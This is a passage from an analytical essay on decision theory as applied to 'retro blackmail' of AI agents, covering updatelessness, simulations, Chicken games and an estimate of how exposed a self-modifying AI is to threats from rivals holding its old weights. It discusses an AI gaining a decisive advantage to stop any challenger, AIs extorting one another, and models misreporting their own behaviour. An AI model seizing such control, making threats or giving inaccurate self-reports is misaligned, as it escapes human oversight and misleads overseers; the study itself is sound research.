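Each s is a position the agent might occupy, and U is the expected utility of doing *a* there while π is followed at every other position. A policy π is a "CDT+X policy" if every act it ever prescribes has the highest causal value for an agent that expects to follow π, so that such an agent has no causal reason to depart from it.

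For X, the argument begins with Generalised Thirding, which makes the probability of each position proportional to the expected number of times the agent will occupy it. With one real agent and one simulation, each position has probability one half.

These definitions can be applied to retro blackmail. Suppose the researcher runs the original code once and releases the virus if that run declines the patch. Assume also that an unpatched agent pays, and let *p* be the probability with which the agent expects to accept the patch. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

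| | If this is the simulation | If this is the real agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the patch | 0 | 150 × (1 − *p*) |
| Decline the patch | 100 + 50*p* | 100 × (1 − *p*) |

An agent that expects to decline has *p* = 0. Giving each column a probability of one half, it expects to lose $75 million if it accepts and $100 million if it declines, so it has reason to change its mind. An agent that expects to accept has *p* = 1. It expects to lose nothing by accepting and $75 million by declining, so it stays put. Accepting is the only CDT policy, and the researcher, seeing this, doesn't release the virus. (By a similar sum, an agent this unsure of its position would refuse to pay even without the patch.)

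The repair is causal in the sense that the agent counts only what it might bring about from wherever it is. The repair changes the agent's belief about its location. The agent also has to care about the real agent's bank balance, even if it is itself only a simulation that the researcher will soon switch off.

An agent that expects to decline has reason to switch whenever the probability that it is the simulation exceeds one third. When it isn't certain that the researcher simulates anyone, Generalised Thirding implies that it should switch if it puts the chance of a simulation above one half. On a rival view, halfing, facing the choice is no evidence that the researcher runs simulations, so the agent needs to put that chance above two thirds.

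Suppose instead that the researcher simulates nobody, but knows that CDT agents turn such patches down and relies on that. There is then no simulated agent that the agent could be, so it is certainly the real one and declines. Even when there is a simulation, the real agent may be able to tell that it isn't the simulated one. The researcher has the original code, whereas the real agent may remember a year of trading that no run of that code could contain. Cooper and colleagues note that a difference as trivial as the colour of twins' shoes can prevent CDT from supporting the best policy in a Prisoner's Dilemma between them.

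They therefore ask whether an agent could identify with the forecast anyway, on the principle that anything that will act exactly as the agent does should count as a copy of it. They describe a predictor by a dependence function, which gives the predictor's behaviour for each policy the agent might have. What they can prove depends on how smooth this function is.

| How the agent forms its beliefs | What the dependence function must be like | Result |
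|---|---|---|
| Counts exact copies of itself | The other party follows the agent's own policy | Every *ex ante* optimal policy is a CDT policy (Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in 1997) |
| Imagines a fixed number of simulations | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | The same |
| Imagines more and more simulations | Continuous | Some sequence of CDT policies for the approximate problems approaches the optimal policies |
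| Imagines simulations that reproduce the effect of small changes in its policy | Differentiable | Every *ex ante* optimal policy is a CDT policy |
| Uses Generalised Generalised Thirding, with no simulations | Differentiable | The same |

Generalised Generalised Thirding weights each party by how strongly its behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. If the researcher's forecast matches the agent's policy exactly, however the researcher arrived at it, the agent can give the forecast the same weight it gives itself. The sums in the blackmail table then apply unchanged, and the agent accepts the patch even though nobody has simulated the agent.

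With this change, the argument works even if the researcher doesn't simulate the agent, but an agent with a year of memories must assign a probability of one half to being a conclusion in somebody else's head. Infinitely many choices of weights also satisfy the definition and lead to the same policies, so the theory determines what the agent may do but not how likely it is to be real. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. A critic could answer that beliefs should be based on the evidence, not on the policies they would justify.

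The theorems show only that the best policy is among the CDT policies, which may also include bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who behaves like the majority of three simulations of her, with some noise. Her best policy is to cooperate 88% of the time, which earns her 2.19 on average. Never cooperating is also a CDT policy and earns 2.08. So is cooperating 36% of the time, which earns 1.68 and is the worst policy available to her.

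Something similar can happen in retro blackmail. Suppose the researcher runs the original code three times and releases the virus if at least two of the runs decline the patch. The agent now has a three in four chance of being a simulation. If it expects to decline, it expects the other two simulations to decline as well, so accepting wouldn't stop the virus. Its only possible effect would be to cost the real agent an extra $50 million, so the agent declines. It would see a reason to accept only if it already expected to do so at least 9% of the time. If the researcher instead releases the virus only when all three runs decline, a single simulation that accepts is enough to prevent the release, so the agent accepts.

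All five results require continuity, and many natural predictors lack it. A researcher who can read the agent's probabilities directly from its code might release the virus if and only if the chance of acceptance is below 5%. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with such a jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy a CDT policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to positions that can't occur.

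They also assume that the agent and its simulation can randomise independently, and show that this assumption is necessary. In their example, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulation of the agent did not take. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing at random earns 50 cents on average. If their coins always land alike, the agent always finds its box empty and should keep its dollar. A CDT agent buys a box anyway, because whatever it believes about the simulation, one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding $3. Programs can have this problem, since a copy that starts from the same random seed produces the same "random" numbers. The objection does not apply to retro blackmail, because accepting the patch requires no randomness.

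Cooper and colleagues call a policy "*ex ante* optimal" if it is best when the agent treats its policy as evidence about everything that depends on it. They don't claim that this standard is causal, and they point out that the causal standard can differ. If Newcomb's predictor goes by the chooser's genes, committing to one box at any time after birth doesn't change the prediction, and CDT still favours taking both. A causal standard would favour one-boxing only if the chooser took a standpoint before birth and imagined intervening on their own genes. The corresponding standpoint for the blackmailed agent is that of its programmers before they wrote the original code, and CDT gives the agent no reason to adopt it now.

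## Can an agent honour commitments it only should have made?

Before the blackmailed agent existed, its programmers could have changed the researcher's forecast by writing a different program. The agent can't do that now, but it can choose as though it were in their place. It would work out what code it should have had and do what an agent with that code would do about the patch, even though nobody ever made the commitment it is honouring. We'll call this retroactive updatelessness. It needs no cutoff at the rewrite, because the agent judges every threat as if from a time before it existed.

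### Acting on a missing commitment

The idea is easiest to see in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills the second box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents that see a full second box take both boxes, because they already know what is inside. The predictor therefore nearly always leaves the second box empty for them, and they average $11,000. An agent that has bound itself to take only the second box when it is full averages $990,010.

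MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, observe that an agent can do just as well without having bound itself. On seeing the full box, it realises that it would have liked to be under a commitment and acts as if it were, and there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this. But if the agent first had the thought in front of the boxes, for reasons that no predictor could have found in its code, honouring a commitment it never made would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

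An agent that wants to reason this way has to change two things. An ordinary CDT agent ranks its acts by

E[U | do(act), observations]

where E[U | …] is expected utility and "do" means that the agent imagines setting its act by hand, without changing anything that led up to the act. An updateless agent ranks decision rules by

E[U | do(decision rule)]

and leaves its observations out. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the agent needs both changes. If it chose a rule but still took the full box for granted, it would take both boxes again.

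In retro blackmail, the answer also depends on what the agent imagines changing. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs with the same source code. If changing one program's decision rule means changing only the physical result of its own compilation, the other program stays the same, and even an updateless CDT agent defects. If it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, the other program changes too, and the agent cooperates. The researcher's copy in retro blackmail corresponds to the other program. The agent could also imagine an earlier change, made to the source code before anyone copied it.

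| What the agent imagines changing | Does the researcher's copy change too? | Answer to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Its own decision rule, after its creation | No | Decline |
| The source code, before anyone copied it | Yes, because the copy inherits the change | Accept |
| The output of its algorithm, wherever anyone runs or predicts it | Yes, as a matter of logic | Accept |

An agent can solve retro blackmail while considering only causal effects, provided it imagines changing its source code early enough, because that is a physical change with ordinary effects. Early *beliefs* alone, as in Meacham's causal rule, wouldn't be enough.

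It is hard to decide how early the agent's standpoint should be. Suppose the researcher never saw the code, but studied the programmers for years and guessed what sort of agent they would write. If the agent chooses from the standpoint of the day before they wrote it, that guess is already fixed, so the agent pays. It could move its standpoint back to before the researcher met the programmers, but someone might already have made a forecast from their university records. Moving further back lets the agent treat more forecasts as open, but it then knows less about the world it is choosing for.

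LDT doesn't need to find a date, because it treats every accurate forecast as depending on the algorithm, whenever the forecast was made. It even covers an independently written program that reasons the same way. However, MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the consequences of this kind of logical change. By contrast, an engineer could install programs at random and record what happens to them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an updateless version of EDT as a probable substitute, since it needs only observed correlations.

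### What the prior has to carry

An agent that judges from before its own existence needs a prior, a set of starting probabilities, and it can't just use its current beliefs. It can still respond to evidence. For example, its policy can be to pay a threatener who is clearly a fanatic and refuse everyone else. But evidence can't reduce the weight of a situation in which the policy matters and the evidence never appears. The agent refuses to pay even when the virus is live because of one such situation, in which the researcher foresees the refusal and releases nothing.

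Abram Demski, in his 2024 defence of an open-minded form of updatelessness, gives an example of how badly this can go. An agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest information, as CDT and EDT agents do. An updateless agent with this prior will act that way on Earth too, for the sake of a reward it would have received in Lizard World.

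The same lizards would make the updateless agent pay blackmailers. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, and refusing to pay saves the agent $100 million on Earth. Paying is still the better policy if the lizards' reward is worth more than about $100 trillion. An ordinary agent would see that it lives on Earth and ignore the lizards. The updateless agent sees this too, but doesn't use it to choose its policy.

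Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, doubted that this was a special problem. He argued that an ordinary agent might also start out convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and that the remedy in both cases is a reasonable prior. Demski answered that an ordinary agent has other remedies, since evidence can lower the probability it gives to the god and its teachers can correct its estimates. Neither remedy works for the lizards, because only the probability the agent originally gave them counts. Demski seems right that the two cases differ, though Dai's remedy would work if anyone knew how to write down a reasonable prior.

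The programmers' prior is a natural candidate, since the agent is supposed to be choosing from their position. But people can't write out their priors in full. Demski imagines designers who have narrowed theirs down to two possibilities and built an AI that could discover which is correct. If acting on an even mixture of the two would end in catastrophe, they would surely want the AI to find the correct one and use it. So they want an agent that can change its mind about which prior it should have started with, yet doesn't give in merely because it sees a live virus. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2026) describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

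### A game of Chicken

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) developed the idea for agents that haven't thought of everything. They worry that early advanced AIs, under pressure to commit before their rivals do, will fix their policies without having thought of important possibilities. They illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve.

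Two drivers each choose whether to dare or swerve, and one of them, Alice, sees her opponent's move before choosing. A normal opponent predicts Alice perfectly and dares only if she would swerve in response. A reckless opponent always dares. Alice loses 10 if they collide, 1 if she swerves when her opponent dares, and nothing if she dares when her opponent swerves. Let *p* be her prior probability that the opponent is reckless.

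| Alice's policy if the other driver dares | Against a normal driver | Against a reckless driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better when 10*p* > 1, which means *p* is above 1/10. The reckless driver corresponds to the fanatic in the blackmail stories, where the threshold was two thirds. The threshold is lower in Chicken because a collision is ten times as bad as giving way.

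Now suppose the possibility of reckless drivers has never occurred to Alice, even as an unlikely one. She plans always to dare and expects every opponent to swerve. Then one dares, and it occurs to her that some drivers might dare no matter what. Macé and colleagues call this awareness growth.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new thought and sticks to its plan. Alice then crashes into every reckless driver she meets, however common they are. Closed-mindedness may also give her no guidance, as would happen if she had just discovered a rule that makes the planned move impossible.

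An *open-minded* agent reasons from time 0, Macé and colleagues' term for the moment from whose standpoint it became updateless. It asks what probabilities it should have had then if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that looks best by those probabilities, among the policies consistent with its past actions. They call this version *ex ante* optimal because the agent does what it now judges would have been best at the outset.

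This differs from ordinary learning. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 5%. She would then lose 0.5 on average by daring and 1 by swerving, so her policy is to dare. She knows that a normal driver would have foreseen this and swerved, so the driver in front of her, who didn't swerve, must be reckless. She keeps going anyway and loses 10. She accepts the crash because the same policy makes normal drivers give way in the other 95% of cases. If she had thought the two types equally likely, she would lose 5 on average by daring, so she would swerve.

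Openness lets an agent repair a bad prior, but Macé and colleagues do not settle how it should choose its revised probabilities. They mention treating the types as equally likely but call that unrealistic. They prefer the idea that Alice might consider what kinds of evolution could have shaped her opponent. One popular proposal is that she keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about, but they note other philosophers' objection that a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

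### When the threatener supplies the idea

A normal driver can exploit an open mind. Suppose Alice would swerve if she thought of reckless drivers, because she would then give them a probability above 1/10. The normal driver foresees this and dares in order to make her think of them. She swerves and loses 1. If she had not thought of them, she would have dared as planned, and the normal driver would have swerved.

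Macé and colleagues therefore define a second version that an opponent can't exploit in this way. This agent revises its policy as an open-minded agent would, unless that would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, Alice keeps daring, and normal drivers have no reason to enlighten her. But she still crashes into the reckless ones. By her own revised probabilities, she loses 10*p* on average instead of 1, or 5 instead of 1 if half of all drivers are reckless.

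No policy meets both aims when *p* is above 1/10. Daring is the only policy that a normal driver can't exploit, but it isn't the best one at the outset. Macé and colleagues prefer the *ex ante* optimal version, and the payoffs support that choice. An Alice who had known about reckless drivers from the start, and thought them equally common, would also have swerved and lost 1 to every normal driver. The exploited Alice does no worse than that, and loses only the advantage of looking tough because she didn't know about reckless drivers.

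She might still want to close her mind on purpose. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, it may lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse, or other agents may respond differently to it. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier for opponents to simulate and so deter more of them. An agent that adopts open-mindedness might therefore abandon it later.

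This kind of openness also doesn't remove the cutoff by itself. Suppose Son-of-CDT had never imagined that someone could keep its original code, and a threatener now tells it about this possibility. It reconsiders from time 0, which for this agent is the rewrite, with the new possibility added to its prior. But the agent already couldn't influence the old copy at that point, so it still pays. It now knows better what it should have thought at the rewrite, but to resist retro blackmail it would have to judge from before its code existed or count logical connections.

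### Learning without giving in

Demski extends the case for openness to situations that involve no new possibilities. He imagines that Omega, in counterfactual mugging, returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. An updateless agent that pays once will pay every week forever, for the sake of a world in which the coin landed the other way. He suspects that many readers who would happily pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth.

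He considers letting the agent's standpoint move gradually forward in time, so that it eventually takes every fact for granted. He offers this to make the problem vivid and doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality. The speed matters a lot for blackmail. Suppose the agent always judges from what it knew at half its present age, and also counts logical connections. If it meets a live virus when it is one year old, it won't take the virus for granted until it is two. The researcher's virus goes off after a day, so the agent refuses, and the researcher can foresee that. An agent that counts only causes isn't protected this way, because the old copy becomes fixed as soon as the agent's standpoint passes the writing of the code.

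Demski also suggests having the possible worlds bargain with each other. In his toy example, the agent has $500, Omega comes five times about the same coin flip, and the agent maximises the *product* of its final wealth in the two branches instead of the average. Paying twice leaves $300 in one branch and, with two prizes of $10,000, $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million and never paying gives 250,000, so the agent pays twice and then stops. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy, but it shows that an agent can give some weight to a world that never happened without paying for that world's benefit indefinitely.

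Demski himself raises the obvious objection that an agent whose standpoint moves has a reason to keep it fixed. Before the agent takes a fact for granted, it can see that it will later act against its present policy. He answers that this reason is only as good as the prior behind it. An agent that suspects its prior contains lizards has some reason to let its later self overrule it.

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks an agent should also be open to revising its philosophical standards. Suppose an AI commits itself to doing whatever a "maximally wise" version of itself would have wanted at time 0, and defines wisdom using its current principles for setting priors. If it later concludes that it shouldn't have been thinking in terms of priors at all, it is still bound by a theory it no longer believes. DiGiovanni wants the agent to accept whatever refinements a wiser version of itself would endorse,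 but he concedes that nobody has specified this well, especially for agents with limited time to think. An agent that could revise everything might also revise its reasons for refusing threats.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no design can remove this tension. He replaces Omega's coin with the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even, and stands to gain $1,000 in one case if it is ready to pay $100 in the other. It values that readiness at 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. If it works out the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it loses that benefit, but knowing the digit might be useful for many other purposes. Soto thinks the same trade-off between learning and strategic firmness arises for every piece of information, and that it is common in Chicken. A driver who waits to see what the opponent does can avoid a crash, but the opponent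 can exploit this by refusing to swerve.

Yudkowsky replied that this picture of agents afraid to learn things didn't match updatelessness as he understood it. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing something. In his view, it is agents that *do* update that information can harm.

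Soto accepted the correction and said that his argument still holds. An updateless agent can learn any fact, but it must still decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. Others can manipulate it if its actions depend too much on what it learns, and it will act stupidly if they depend too little. No rule determines the right amount independently of the agent's prior, and two agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

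Both views fit the blackmail example. Suppose the agent pays only when it has evidence that the threatener is a fanatic. Fanatics turn up with probability *u* and researchers with probability *v*, and a fraction *f* of the researchers can fake the evidence. On average, this policy loses 100*u* + 100*fv*, in millions, while always refusing loses 150*u*. Relying on the evidence is therefore better if *fv* is less than half of *u*. If researchers are ten times as common as fanatics, fewer than one in twenty researchers must be able to fake the evidence for the policy to be better. The agent has nothing to fear from looking at the evidence, as Yudkowsky says. But if it estimates *u*, *v* and *f* from its dealings with threateners, they have a reason to mislead it.

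The two also make different predictions, though neither has a proof. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to coordinate well. Soto thinks most superintelligences probably won't settle on the same degree of updatelessness, partly because each will face opponents as sophisticated as itself.

### Getting there from causal decision theory

Even if the remaining problems had good solutions and a CDT agent had a complete description of retroactive updatelessness, it would adopt only part of the rule. It would want most of it, because the rule agrees with Son-of-CDT about every forecast that its self-modification can influence. But it would still see refusing threateners who hold its original code as a loss, so it would adopt the rule with the cutoff restored.

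*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks what could persuade someone who doesn't follow updateless decision theory (UDT) to act as though they did. The least controversial motive is a general commitment to act on whatever one would have committed to. But it gives no reason to honour a commitment in a problem one was "born into", and every CDT agent is born into retro blackmail.

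An agent might instead care about worlds other than the one it observes. That could lead an EDT agent to pay in counterfactual mugging without modifying itself, but not an orthodox CDT agent, since its actions have no effects in those other worlds. Suspecting that they might be simulations does work for CDT agents, even in problems that began before they existed. But to predict an agent that wants paperclips, Omega could simulate one that reasons identically but wants staplers. The simulated agent would then have no reason to help the real one get paperclips, so a CDT agent that might be either loses much of its motive to help.

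The remaining motive is finding the alternatives unacceptable. People often reject a theory because they can't accept what it prescribes, and someone who rejects CDT over retro blackmail isn't using CDT to make that judgement. A program that evaluates everything with Lewis's formula has no other basis for judging CDT. It could have one if its makers had left it uncertain about decision theory, or had given it something like DiGiovanni's deference to a wiser self. But a pure CDT agent wouldn't add either of these without an exception for its old code, because it would calculate that the exception saves money.

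In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes treating the updateless theories as a separate project about which commitments to make, rather than as rivals to CDT. This might reduce the philosophical disagreement, since nearly everyone agrees that a person should commit to refusing a blackmailer who hasn't yet made a prediction. It doesn't help the CDT agent, which still chooses its commitments by the causal standard.

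The agent's makers can install the retroactive rule without giving up CDT themselves, since they choose the code before anyone can copy it. An agent that starts with this rule also has reason to keep it. The agent judges its options from a point before its code existed, and from there, a program that would later switch to Son-of-CDT gives the researcher a reason to release the virus.

A CDT agent might still adopt the rule later, if an argument convinces it for reasons other than causal expected utility. This protects it from people who have its original code only if they could have predicted the change, in which case the original code already contained whatever made the agent open to the argument.

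## How large would the remaining exposure be for an advanced AI?

A CDT agent that keeps an exception for its old code will continue to lose money to some threateners. The blackmail stories can't show how much, because they assume a researcher who has the code, predicts perfectly and wants the money. A real AI might meet many such threateners or none. In the 2018 exchange between Cohen and Yudkowsky, one thought the problem would almost never matter, and the other thought the AI could lose nearly everything it stood to gain.

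### The factors

The expected loss is easier to think about as a product:

expected loss = N × H × M × T × L

- N is the number of rivals capable of making a serious threat.
- H is the chance that a given rival holds enough information from before the rewrite to forecast what the AI will do.
- M is the chance that the rewrite then fails to reach this rival, or fails to persuade it.
- T is the chance that the rival then makes a threat because it expects the AI to give in.
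- L is what the AI loses if the rival does so.

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A rival that stole the AI's code is probably readier to make threats than the average rival, so if theft is the main way to get the code, T has to be the chance for thieves. The word "because" in the definition of T excludes fanatics, who would threaten anyone. L is the payment ($100 million in the blackmail stories), not the damage that the payment prevents.

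The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In the early scenario, the AI rewrites itself within days of its creation, while the only copies of the original are on its developer's servers, and then publishes proof of its new code. In the late scenario, people around the world have had copies of the original for a year.

| | Early rewrite, few rivals | Late rewrite, code widely copied |
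|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 20 |
| H | 5% | 80% |
| M | 30% | 50% |
| T | 10% | 10% |
| L, as a share of the AI's resources | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss | 0.03% | 8% |

The late loss is about 270 times the early one. The spread of the code contributes a factor of 16, the extra rivals a factor of 10, and the greater difficulty of reaching them less than a factor of 2. T and L are the same in both columns because the date of a rewrite doesn't obviously change them.

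The AI's likely loss depends on whether the rivals act alike. Each of the twenty rivals has a 4% chance of making a threat. If they decide independently, there is a 44% chance that none of them does, and otherwise the AI most likely loses a tenth or two of its resources. If the rivals are so alike that either all of them threaten or none do, there is a 96% chance that the AI loses nothing and a 4% chance that it loses everything. The average loss is then 4% rather than 8%, because twenty demands of a tenth each add up to twice the AI's resources, and it can't lose more than it has.

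### Opposed estimates

Cohen was more than 99% confident that an aligned, superintelligent causal decision-maker would bring about an "existential win", meaning roughly that humanity's long-term future is secure. ("Aligned" means that the AI wants what its makers would want it to want.) He said he would also trust whatever successor such an agent handed power to. As a fallback, he argued that an AI that is the first of its kind and has no built-in limits will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building something that can challenge it. N is then zero, and the other factors don't matter. He added that even a limited AI would achieve an existential win only if it could prevent challengers, and by that point a better decision theory would add nothing. He admitted that resting his case on this argument would concede a good deal.

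Yudkowsky thought CDT might be tolerable in a first AI with a limited job, such as stopping an unaligned AI that somebody else builds three months later from destroying the world. The AI would have to think only about things near it in space, time and probability, and lack both general superintelligence and the freedom to modify itself. Without those limits, he expected an LDT agent to take everything from it, or at least nearly all the gains from trade, by the $9.99 argument. He therefore considered CDT unfit for ambitious projects, such as having an AI work out and carry out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In the product, he takes H, M and T to be close to 1 for an LDT rival and L to be very large, so one such rival is enough to make the exposure large.

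The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. An AI that lost 8% of its resources to threats could still secure humanity's future. Losing the gains from trade may also be bearable. If an AI has 100 units of resources on its own and its fair share of trade would bring it 10 more, losing that whole share leaves it with about 9% less than it would have had. Threats of real harm are more serious, since they can leave the AI with less than it started with. Cohen and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether capable rivals will exist.

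Cohen's fallback argument requires the first AI to use its lead before others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October. Yudkowsky's three months was a reasonable guess if later lags are similar to today's. Whether a few months is long enough to prevent all rivals depends on how quickly the leader can turn its advantage into control, and nobody has good evidence about that.

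### Copies that outlast the rewrite

For present AI systems, the closest thing to original code is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can stage a blackmail attempt against the model a thousand times and count how often it pays.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the sharing of weights as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it, but people keep the copies they already have. The report also notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt one. Even if every user did adopt the fix, it wouldn't help against retro blackmail, because the threatener needs only one unfixed copy.

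A model's weights can also spread before the company wants them to. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first fought to take down model weights that had begun to circulate. A few months later, in July 2023, it released its next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

A developer may have good reasons to keep the original. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to reduce the harm of retiring models and to be able to bring them back. Such an archive adds to H only if someone breaks into it or the developer itself becomes the threatener. Still, a rewritten AI can't count on every copy of its old self being deleted.

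An old copy of an AI becomes less useful to a threatener as the AI changes. Small changes may not matter much. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour. They took most of the correct answers from the untrained model, on the grounds that their small updates preserved much of its behaviour. However, in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so its self-description partly matched the model as it was before training. Weights also leave out the instructions, memories and tools an AI is using, so a threatener who lacks these is predicting a slightly different agent.

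### How well AI systems predict one another

The blackmail stories depend on a predictor, and a rival AI is the obvious candidate. AI systems can already read an opponent's program fairly easily. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the source code of 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that use randomness were harder to predict. Current models are well ahead of o4-mini and would probably do better.

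An opponent seems much easier to forecast when its rules are known. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 forecast the moves of simple algorithms that adapt to the other player in a hide-and-seek game. When given the algorithm's rules, the model predicted the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 at 96% of the test points. In a separate test, it had only the record of earlier rounds, and its typical error was about 25 percentage points. An AI that keeps its original code private may therefore be much harder to forecast than one whose code has spread.

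Weights are much harder to read than a short list of rules, but a model's behaviour can be predicted without reading them. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to train a copy of the target model to forecast the target's behaviour, using answers collected by querying the target. Only someone who has the weights can use this method.

A rival without them can study other models instead. Blandfort and Pawar measured twelve models (counting some twice, with and without extended reasoning) on nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They compared ways of predicting which situations would bring out the behaviour in a given model. The average behaviour of the other models correlated at 0.53 with the model's own, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Predictions by an outside AI that read the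 model's own record correlated at 0.28.

Several other results suggest that capable models behave alike. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that small programs written to imitate one frontier model's strategic choices could be refitted to predict other frontier models almost as well, except for OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B. In the card games of *GENSTRAT* (2026), models of similar ability agreed with each other more often than models from the same company did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with accurate models. If this continues, H will rise as rivals improve, even if nobody steals anything. A threatener could then learn a lot about its victim by examining itself, and the twenty rivals in the late scenario would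 be more likely to act together.

More capable models may also be more predictable individually. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used some of a model's answers to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the most capable models' decisions, but much less of the variation in weaker models' decisions.

This evidence is limited. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' behaviour did not help predict when AI agents would violate a policy during a longer task, and giving in to blackmail may be more like that than like changing an answer in a quiz. None of these researchers tested whether one AI could foresee how another would respond to a threat after redesigning itself. But a threatener that somehow knew its victim reasoned causally would need little of this evidence, because it could work out the victim's response from the payoffs, as Soares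 and Fallenstein did.

### Persuading or deterring the threatener

An AI that has made itself refuse new threats will want rivals to believe that it will refuse, but telling them so won't help much. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' descriptions of how they would behave had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading addition to a maths problem would not change its answer, but the answer changed in nine trials out of ten. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour, and helped more than explanations written by other models. A rival might therefore learn something from an AI's reasons for refusing earlier demands.

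Automation could make M larger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI agents. If someone delegates a threat this way, even perfect proof may arrive when nobody can call the threat off.

T depends heavily on what a threat costs the threatener. If the threatener gains G when the victim pays and loses C when the victim refuses, it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of payment is above C / (C + G). For the researcher with the virus, this threshold is 150 / 250, or 60%, though a cautious researcher would want a higher chance. If carrying out the threat cost only $5 million, the threshold would be 5 / 105, or about 5%.

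Suppose half of all AIs would pay, and the threatener's forecasts are right 88% of the time, which was o4-mini's best score. The researcher with the virus threatens only the AIs expected to pay. The threatener with the $5 million cost threatens everyone, because even an AI expected to refuse has a 12% chance of paying. An LDT agent would receive that threat too, so the loss has little to do with CDT. A threatener with costs this low would start leaving out the AIs expected to refuse only if its forecasts were right more than about 95% of the time. Better prediction could therefore make CDT's particular weakness matter more, though it would also spare some agents that refuse.

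Researchers can vary these costs in experiments. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses short stories about threats, with the threatener's cost left blank to be filled in. In one, a businessman presses a mayor for a city contract, and the blank is the price of hiring a private investigator to dig up dirt. Experiments like this can show how an AI responds to a threat, but not how many real rivals would want to make one.

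### Agents out of reach

The universe may also contain agents so far away that no signal could ever pass between them and the AI. Anything one says about them is speculative. They can't have the AI's code or receive any proof, so M is 1, though they might guess that AIs like it exist. Even so, a CDT agent wouldn't pay them, because it pays only if paying causes the harm to stop, and nothing it does can affect them. An EDT or LDT agent might see a connection between its choice and theirs, so it could have more to worry about here than a CDT agent. The CDT agent does, however, miss out on the cooperation with similar reasoners that Oesterheld describes.

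A threatener that is merely very far away could send a machine to collect payment on the spot. A CDT agent would pay such a threatener, as it does when faced with any forecast-based commitment.

### Measurement and judgement

Developers could estimate H fairly well for a particular AI. They can check whether its weights are public, track how far behind its rivals are, and test how accurately other models forecast its behaviour using an old copy. They could measure part of M by showing rival models proof of a change and checking whether their forecasts move. They could also observe how often an AI gives in to staged threats of different sizes. But N, T and L depend on which agents will exist later, what those agents will want and how much they will be able to take, so for now people can only make judgements about them.

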